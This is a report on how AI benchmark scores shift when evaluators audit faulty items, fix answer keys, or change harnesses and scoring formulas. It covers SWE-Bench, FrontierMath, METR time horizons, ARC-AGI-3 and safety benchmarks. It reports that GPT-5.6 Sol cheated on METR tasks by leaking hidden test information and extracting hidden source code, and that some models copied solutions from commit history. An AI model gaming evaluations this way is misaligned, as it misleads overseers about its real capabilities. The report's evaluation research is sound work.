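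Leaked answers are another explanation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, which included later changes to the code. An evaluator can prevent this by deleting the later history before the test, as Epoch AI does for Verified, but that doesn't help if the model saw the solution in training.

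A model can also pass an overly strict test by guessing well. If a test requires one particular error message, a model that follows the project's usual wording may produce it without having seen the answer. A high pass rate on broken items is therefore a reason to suspect contamination but not proof of it.

### Wrong answers that passed

OpenAI's Verified audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with and left the other 362 unreviewed, so it couldn't reveal much about wrong patches that passed. It may also have missed some overly strict tests, since o3 would have passed a broken problem reliably if it had memorized the answer.

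In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests in all 500 Verified problems. They asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to read each problem's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a problem only when both models answered no. On 206 problems that earlier evidence had marked as overly strict or sound, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the problems in Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because there was no set of Pro problems known to be sound for measuring false alarms.

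The 30 best public submissions to Verified passed 31% of the flagged problems on average and 88% of the rest. The flagged problems may be harder, which could explain some of this gap. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the suspect tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, so some of the 61% probably passed only because the tests had become too weak. If every newly passing patch were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 problems, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound.

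Other researchers have looked for wrong patches that pass the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that the grader runs only the test files that the original developers changed, which may not cover everything a new patch could break. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on Verified were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) goes further by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests to catch them. Aggarwal and Hu report that these stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed in the top 30 submissions.

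Together, the two sets of results suggest that Verified scores may be too high overall, although OpenAI's audit alone suggests that they are too low. A submission that passed 375 problems would lose about 75 under the stronger tests and would typically gain no more than about 45 if the strict tests were loosened. The comparison is rough because AI models wrote both sets of revised tests and the two studies may have used different submissions.

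### Finding bad items by statistics

Some benchmarks have thousands of items, so reading every one takes a lot of work. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead start from a table of which models got which items right. Their method, developed at Stanford, flags items with an odd pattern of answers for experts to check.

It relies on a strong assumption, which is that a model's average score contains all the information the benchmark has about its ability. Truong and colleagues show that there must then be a single underlying ability, θ, and that the chance of a right answer depends only on θ and the item's difficulty, z:

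P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The Rasch model, long used in educational testing, assumes that a more able AI model is more likely to get any item right, so models that pass one item should also tend to pass the others. If an item correlates negatively with the rest, stronger models are doing worse on it than weaker ones, and the item may be flawed.

One item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses the slang word "bird" for a woman while asking for a character based on a harmful stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and scored higher than models that understood it. In GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the grader accepted "$7" for one question but not "$7.00", so the result depended on how a model formatted its answer.

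Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using answers from between 40 and 91 models on each. They estimated each item's average correlation with the other items and gave the 50 most suspicious to reviewers. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the items from the medical benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had real faults. Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) presents this figure as the result for all nine benchmarks, but Truong and colleagues write "up to 84%". The figure is also not an estimate of b, because the reviewers saw only the most suspicious items.

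The single-ability assumption is doubtful for many benchmarks. MMLU, for instance, covers 57 subjects from chemistry to philosophy. Truong and colleagues show that two good items can correlate negatively when they draw on different abilities. The method therefore can't replace expert review.

Statistical screening of models' answers can also miss bad items. If the answer key is wrong and every model is marked wrong, the scores on that item don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which is a lot for an agent benchmark with expensive runs. Even then, many models have similar training data and designs, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of human test-takers would.

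Still, the method found faults that people had missed. An earlier team had reviewed GSM8K by hand and marked 88 of the 997 questions used here as invalid, and the Stanford reviewer found 16 more. Because GSM8K is saturated, correcting even a few questions can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which moved from third lowest to second place after an earlier revision of the benchmark.

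Many of the faults were in the grading. When people checked the first 100 GSM8K questions in one public set of results, they found about 30 invalid, and 93% of those had grading problems.

### Correcting a clinical answer key

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can read a patient's notes and calculate one of 55 medical scores, which doctors use in decisions such as whether to admit someone to hospital. To produce the answer key, GPT-4 extracted facts from the notes, and short programs combined those facts into a score. In one case GPT-4 appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice.

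In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) checked the 1,047 test items in three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each existing answer five times, and an answer counted as a likely error if at least four runs found a fault. This flagged 279 answers (26.6%). Next, five fresh runs recalculated each answer without seeing the old one, and agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 items. Of those, 220 new answers differed from the old ones by more than 5%, and for another 66 the notes lacked enough information or didn't fit the question, for a total of 286 probable errors, or at least 27% of the test.

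The close match between the two stages is only weak confirmation, because Gemini could have misread the same scoring rule in both. In the last stage, three doctors therefore recalculated 50 of the answers on which the old and new keys disagreed most, usually without seeing either key. Each item had one doctor, whose answer served as the reference and was not checked by a second doctor. The new key agreed with the doctors on 37 of the 50 items and the old key on 10. Because these were the most disputed items, the old key's 20% agreement doesn't estimate its overall accuracy.

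Ye and colleagues also graded four leading models of February 2026 with both the old and new answer keys. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the old key, and 16 to 23 points higher on the new one. The increases varied by about seven points, as much as the gap between the best and worst models on the old key. Knowing only that 27% of the answers were probably wrong wouldn't have been enough to predict how much each model's score would rise, or whether their order would change.

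A faulty answer key can also affect training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one to match the old answers and one to match the new. The copy trained on the new answers scored 13.5 points higher on the doctors' 50 items. Training on the faulty answers may even raise a model's score on the old test, because the model learns the same mistakes.

The benchmark's makers released corrected versions while Ye and colleagues were finishing their study. The team still used the original version because most published scores were based on it, probably including those Anthropic reported when it launched its healthcare product in January 2026.

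### How far to trust the auditor

AI models have made audits much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 42% for safety benchmarks, 14% for coding and 13% for mathematics. In the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, however, about 40% of the problems in the first version had errors.

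These rates depend on how often the auditing agent is right. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had made independently. The agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed. 58% of its findings matched one of those repairs, but the maintainers hadn't fixed everything, so some of the unmatched findings were probably genuine. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be well above or below 25.7%.

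Human auditors also disagree, as the counts of 200 and 249 for SWE-Bench Pro show, and they may have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI sells coding models that compete on both benchmarks it audited. Results from Aggarwal and Hu at Purdue University support OpenAI's conclusion that many items reject correct patches, but these results are not fully independent, because one of the two AI judges was an OpenAI model and some of the problems used to check the judges came from OpenAI's 2024 review.

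Outsiders can check such an audit more thoroughly if they have the list of broken items and each model's result on every item, from which they can calculate q. If they also have the patches, they can apply a new grader to them without rerunning the coding agents, as Aggarwal and Hu did for the top 30 Verified submissions.

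## The same models scored again under a changed standard

Some evaluators have gone beyond audits and rescored the same models. In 2026 Epoch AI corrected a large part of FrontierMath, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, changed its tasks and then its formula. At least a few models now have scores under both the old and new standards.

### Corrected problems in FrontierMath

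A model answers a FrontierMath problem by submitting a short Python function, and a program checks whether its output matches the answer key. Epoch AI released the second version of the benchmark on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the three lower tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, the hardest. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

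Epoch AI had expected far fewer than 42% of FrontierMath's problems to be faulty. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10%, which seemed conservative because Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Models had together already solved 57% of the benchmark. If 42% of it was faulty, either they had solved nearly every sound problem or they could pass many of the faulty ones.

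GPT-5 Pro has Tier 4 scores on both versions. It solved six of the old version's 48 private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the new version's 41 private problems, it scored 19.5%, or eight problems, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that copies results from Epoch AI's data files.

Three small steps would account for the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has a changelog entry from January 2026 about a grader fault in one problem. Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four other models had solved it, which brought GPT-5 Pro's score to seven out of 48, or 14.6%. Removing seven problems it hadn't solved raises the score to seven out of 41, or 17.1%, and one more solved problem raises it to eight out of 41, or 19.5%. This reconstruction may miss a step, because Epoch AI also reran some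 models in November 2025 with ten times the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write).

These numbers also allow a rough check of Epoch AI's shortcut of scaling up old scores. The shortcut turns GPT-5 Pro's original 13% into about 21%, and its January score into 24%. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so both are fairly close to the 19.5% from the new run.

According to an unconfirmed report, GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose much further, from 35% to 73%, which is slightly more than the corrections alone could produce. The scores correspond to 17 problems on the old version and 30 on the new one. If all the faulty problems were in the private set, Epoch AI left 29 private problems unchanged. Even if all 17 of GPT-5.5's original successes were among those 29 and it then solved all 12 corrected problems, its total would be 29, one short of the reported 30. More realistically,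 it would solve the corrected problems about as often as the unchanged ones, for a total of about 24, or 59%. If the report is right, something else added about six problems.

The published settings don't explain the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the same prompt and million-token limit as the page for the old version, and the tenfold increase in that limit came months before GPT-5.5. The two scores may come from different levels of reasoning effort, or the second run may have been lucky. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* illustrates how much repeated attempts can matter, since GPT-5.4 (xhigh) solved 38% of Tier 4 at least once in ten runs, equal to the score of the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro.

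The ranking of the models reportedly changed little. This is plausible because broken problems can only reorder models that pass them at very different rates, and hardly any model will match a wrong answer in a private answer key. OpenAI's models could be an exception, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 old Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Its models could in principle have learned the wrong answers. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI has and 55% of the others, whereas leaked answers would have raised its score on the problems that OpenAI has. Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

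Mixing scores from the two versions disrupts rankings more than the corrections do. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh, with 39.6%, among models tested on the new version, but that score dates from April, before the new version existed. Epoch AI's shortcut would raise the score to about 66% and move the model to eighth place.

The corrections matter most for the trend in scores. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was 29 out of 48, or 60%. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra has scored 97.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 100%. If Epoch AI had kept the old problems, progress would have appeared to stop at around 60%, and readers might well have attributed this to the models' limits.

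Epoch AI doesn't rerun every model after every change. When it found a misstated Tier 4 problem in January, it reran that one problem for every model that had scored over 10%. This took little compute, and leaving out the weaker models was fairly safe because each could have gained at most two points. When Epoch AI increased the token budget, it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so older ones kept scores from the smaller budget. Any chart that combines scores from the two budgets probably makes progress look slightly faster than it was.

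### New tasks for METR's time horizons

METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it expects the model to complete half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

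Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January. METR removed 15 of the old 170, revised 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. It mainly wanted more long tasks, but it also fixed or dropped tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy loopholes. At the same time, it replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It then tested 14 of its 33 models again. These are seven for which it lists both estimates:

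| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

All seven models kept the same ranking, but the trend became steeper because the older models' scores fell and the recent models' scores rose. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the estimated growth from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold.

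The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because METR didn't retest any model from before 2023 and reused the old estimates for the start of the new trend line.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different quantity, which it considers an acceptable tradeoff for a better test. It also notes that nearly all the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals describe how much the estimates could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Since 102 of the 228 tasks are unchanged, the old and new estimates should agree more closely than the intervals suggest.

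The new harness affected scores less than the new tasks did. METR separated the two effects by testing three models with every combination of old and new tasks and harnesses. On the old tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, it scored 116 and 119. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed between 56 and 59 minutes in all four combinations. In a larger comparison of five models on the old tasks, however, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria.

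METR did not rescore 19 models, some because their developers had withdrawn them and others because they were too weak to affect the trend. As with FrontierMath, this created a risk that readers would compare scores from different scales. In January, GPT-5 had a new estimate of 214 minutes, while its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had only its old estimate of 173. A reader who overlooked the difference would have concluded that the successor was worse, although it had led by 173 minutes to 138 on the old tasks. METR added a new estimate for the successor in February. The questions and answers on METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still give GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches the estimate from the old tasks.

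### New formulas for the same runs

In March 2026 METR changed its estimates again, this time without new model runs, because it had found a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had been adding a penalty for steep curves, proportional to β², which made every curve too flat. The strongest models pass most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at an even longer task length. The penalty had therefore lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models, and it tended to shorten those of weak ones.

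Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had risen from 289 to 320 minutes in January because of the new tasks, and the fix undid most of that gain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, now gives about 4.9 hours (294 minutes).

Because the penalty favoured strong models over weak ones, it had also exaggerated growth, but probably not by much. Over two years, a doubling time of 89 days means 8.2 doublings. Cutting the last value by 20% removes about 0.3 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. This estimate uses only the end points, and refitting the whole trend could give a somewhat different number. Still, an error that matters a good deal for one model's level can have little effect on an exponential trend.

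The same METR post tests how much other reasonable choices would change the result for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, which had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 depending on the curve used. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. The model had been failing a few very easy tasks, and the formula could fit those failures only by flattening the curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

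Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by only 5–10%. METR doubts that contamination caused the larger drop, although the pattern suggests it. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR favours the explanation that a handful of tasks can greatly affect one model's horizon. Even at the lower figure, Opus 4.6 is ahead of GPT-5.2, whose horizon is about 5.9 hours.

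All these alternatives fall within the published 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In a METR (2026) note, one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision. Critics had already made the same complaint. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks were in that range.

Changing the formula can alter a ranking more when the score combines several benchmarks. Gilda and Gilda re-ranked two public leaderboards from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models on the same set of benchmarks. They replaced each model's average with its lowest score, arguing that strength in one area shouldn't hide a serious weakness in another. On HELM Lite, which has 54 models and ten benchmarks, no model is in the top five under both methods, and one model moves 21 places.

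Most of this change probably comes from the units. One of the ten benchmarks, WMT-14, tests translation and is scored with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Good translators often choose different words, so even excellent translations score well below 1. Gilda and Gilda report 0.26 for this test, compared with 0.97 for the best model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A strong model's lowest score will almost always be its translation score, so the new ranking orders the leading models largely by their translation scores. For example, a hypothetical model with 0.90 on nine tests and 0.25 in translation would rank below one with 0.50 on the nine and 0.26 in translation.

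A fairer comparison would put the ten benchmarks on a common scale, such as each model's rank on each benchmark, before taking the minimum. The second leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, is a better test because it has no BLEU score, and there four of the top five stay the same. The formula still matters for individual models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. That is useful to someone who needs a model for mathematics, but it is a poor reason for everyone else to discard the average.

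Publishers can also change how models rank by replacing one part of a combined score, even if no model has improved. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026, a different model took the lead.

### Whether cheating counts as success

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on one grading decision. METR (2026) tested the model for OpenAI in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tried in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The model sometimes put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

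METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these ways to score the cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh for some of them. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. If the model cheats mainly when a task is hard, leaving those attempts out also makes it look better than it is.

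GPT-5.6 Sol's rank also depends on the choice. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that the model is either somewhat behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or far ahead of it. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set of tasks as nearly saturated within weeks of the set's release.

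The result is close to useless as evidence about growth. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. At METR's January doubling times of 89 to 131 days, the best horizon should have reached roughly 23 to 32 hours by late June. The first estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean no growth since February, and the third would mean more than four doublings in four months.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That seems a reasonable way to judge one model, but nobody can then use the judgement as evidence that the trend has continued. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

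A new run might settle more than further regrading. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might produce more attempts without cheating. But new instructions would change the test, so METR would also have to rerun some earlier models.

Better detection could lower, but not raise, METR's older time-horizon estimates without any new runs. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people review the flagged ones before deciding how to score them. A trick that the reviewers missed in 2025 still counts as a success, but anyone with the saved transcripts could search them again with a better detector.

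### Harnesses and providers

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Its first published scores changed within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in the March 2026 version of the foundation's paper, at 0.37%, but Claude Opus 4.6 led in the April revision with 0.50%. The revision mattered little because both models failed almost completely.

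The harness made a much bigger difference in September, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long task. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models.

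Comparing Claude Opus 5's July score of about 30% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would be misleading in a ranking or a trend, because part of the improvement comes from the harness. The higher score may be more informative for someone judging what GPT-6 Astra can do with good tools. GPT-6 Astra's two scores measure different things, so neither corrects the other.

As with ARC-AGI-3, reported scores on FrontierMath have differed widely. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems when told to use Python. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, used more compute, or tested on different problems (180 from an earlier version of the set, compared with Epoch AI's 290). With so many possible causes, the 21-point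 gap is weak evidence for any one of them. It is far larger than the differences Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified when it changed only the harness.

Even with the same harness, connection errors from the company serving a model can lower its first score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the old Tier 4, three of the 48 problems still failed with connection errors after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model solved nine problems, for a published score of 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had also solved those three. Grok 4 had errors on eight of the 48 problems and solved only one, for a score of 2%, so it could in theory have scored as high as 19%. The likely losses are much smaller, since both models failed most of the problems that did run.

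Such errors are easy to fix later. Epoch AI had no trouble when it reran Gemini 2.5 Pro after a similar episode. But the errors are most common soon after a model's release, when the most people are looking at its score. Epoch AI accepted them in both cases because it wanted to publish quickly.

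## What new methods do to safety scores

When Epoch AI found a mistake in FrontierMath, a mathematician could work out the right answer. Safety benchmarks, which test for unsafe behaviour such as bias, deception or help with harmful requests, seldom have answers that can be checked this way. Somebody has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and reasonable people disagree, so a new method can change a safety score without showing that the old one was wrong.

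### Why safety scores are hard to correct

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 210 safety benchmarks with the way engineers measure risk, which is by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. About 79% of the benchmarks mainly report the share of passes or failures, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less serious harm. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

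A pass on most of these benchmarks means only that the model didn't misbehave on prompts somebody had thought of in advance. According to the review, 81% of the benchmarks cover only known risks, 89% use a fixed dataset, and 68% test only a single exchange. A pass on a hard mathematics problem is better evidence, because a model can rarely solve one by accident, while a model that writes gibberish passes every test of refusing harmful requests.

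Disagreement between raters makes re-scoring harder to interpret. Suppose the original panel judged 10% of a model's saved replies harmful and a new panel judges 15% harmful. The original panel may have missed some harm, or the two panels may hold different values. Yu and colleagues argue that systematic disagreement between demographic groups is useful information because it shows whose values a benchmark reflects. A publisher who keeps only the majority verdict loses that information.

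Many publishers don't properly report how much their raters agree. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The correction matters when most replies are harmless. Two raters who each label 90% of replies harmless at random will agree 82% of the time. If they agree on 88%, their agreement is only a third of the way from chance to perfect ((0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33). Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

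New methods can also change what a safety score measures. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often real users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 85% of its requests for sexual content. But requests for sexual content are over 100 times more common in a public collection of real conversations. By the formula, about one user query in 110 would be a request for sexual content that the model answers, compared with one in 90,000 for self-harm. (The paper reports 0.12% for sexual content, but its formula gives 0.9%.) These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's.

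The same team's test of replies to teenagers in distress shows how much such a change can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each replied inadequately to 12.5% of the prompts about suicide attempts, so they tie on an ordinary score. When Yu and colleagues weighted the failures by severity and by the estimated number of teenage users, GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times as large as Claude Sonnet 5's. Most of that difference comes from the estimate that ChatGPT has 59% of these users and Claude 3%. The weighted figure is useful to a health ministry but is little help in judging which model gives better advice.

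Often there is no single old standard to replace. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. Evaluators differ in the attacks they try, the number of attempts they allow and the graders they use.

A safety score can change when someone reruns the test, even if the method stays the same. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool that scores models from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points. The paper reports that this gap fell to 0.9 points after nine runs and concludes that ten runs are enough. But the average of nine runs always differs from the average of all ten by one ninth of the gap between the omitted run and the ten-run average, and 8.3/9 is about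 0.9. The small gap therefore follows from arithmetic and is not evidence that ten runs are enough. If the runs vary roughly along a bell curve, the ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a ten-point difference between two single runs would be unremarkable.

### An audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety, another of Stanford's HELM leaderboards, averages the results of five benchmarks into one safety score. Four of the five include requests that a model ought to refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether those four measure a single property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used the results of 81 models on the leaderboard in June 2026.

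They began by checking whether the four benchmarks still separate the models. On three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), almost every model passed almost every item, and average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. These three are saturated for the 81 models tested, although they might still separate weaker ones. HarmBench had a pass rate of 67%, so it provides most of the leaderboard's information about differences in refusal.

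Stewart and colleagues then made a table of how the 81 models did on 398 HarmBench items. Two AI judges had already rated each reply on a five-point scale, and the team counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. The team fitted statistical models to this table. The basic one extends the Rasch formula that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − z))

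Here θ is the AI model's tendency to refuse, z is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models with high and low θ. If refusal is a single property, one θ for each AI model should predict its results about as well as several would.

The main alternative gives each AI model three values, or factors, one for each kind of item in HarmBench: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests with longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. To compare the alternatives, the team hid a random fifth of the results, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They did this five times with different splits.

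They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over all the hidden results. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting a 50% chance of a pass scores 0.693. Always predicting a 67% chance would score about 0.63.

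| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One factor | 0.470 |
| One factor, with a minimum chance of passing for each item | 0.322 |
| Three factors, by kind of request | 0.258 |
| Seven factors, by kind of harm | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 means that a model typically assigned the actual result a probability of 72%, and 0.258 means 77%. The improvement is moderate, but the three-factor model did better on all five splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-factor model, which predicted only slightly better and needed many more parameters.

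Copyright accounts for much of the improvement. Whether a model can recite a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with declining to help a criminal. The copyright factor correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two factors, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. When the team left out the copyright items, the two-factor model still did better every time, but by much less, scoring 0.278 against 0.293 for the one-factor model (lower is better). The team made this comparison only with the basic one-factor model. The improved one-factor model, which did far better on the full set, might have closed the gap.

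The team also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measures one property, two models with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever made them. But on 13 items, the likelihood differed by developer. When the team matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still showed a difference. This fits the idea that the single score had mixed different behaviours, but Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate matching can also hide real differences between the developers.

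Stewart and colleagues calculated no new ranking, so it is unclear how many models would change places. An invented example shows how it could happen:

| Model | Harmful requests (298 items) | Copyright (100 items) | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 86.2% |
| B | 88% | 88% | 88.0% |

B ranks higher, although A is the better choice for anyone worried about weapons or fraud. Real gaps can be about this size. The Anthropic models passed 88.9% of items on average and the OpenAI models 86.6%, a gap that a nine-point difference on copyright alone would be enough to produce. A large gap is much safer to interpret. Closed models passed 78% of items and open ones 51%, and the matching test found no item that worked differently for the two groups.

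The results apply only to this set of models, many of which come from the same few developers and share training methods. They also depend on the two AI judges and the strict rule for a pass, because the team didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grader. The audit shows that one factor is too few, but not that three is the right number. Even with these limits, anyone can repair the old models' scores without running the models again, by using the item-level results that HELM publishes to report the three kinds of request separately.

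### Do safety scores track general capability?

Researchers asked whether some safety scores measured safety at all before they asked how many properties a safety score mixes together. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argued that many safety scores largely measure how capable a model is, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

The study measured each model's capability with a weighted combination of its scores on 12 capability benchmarks, using the weights that best separated the models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation between 26 chat models. The study then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with all safety scores adjusted so that higher means safer.

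| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |

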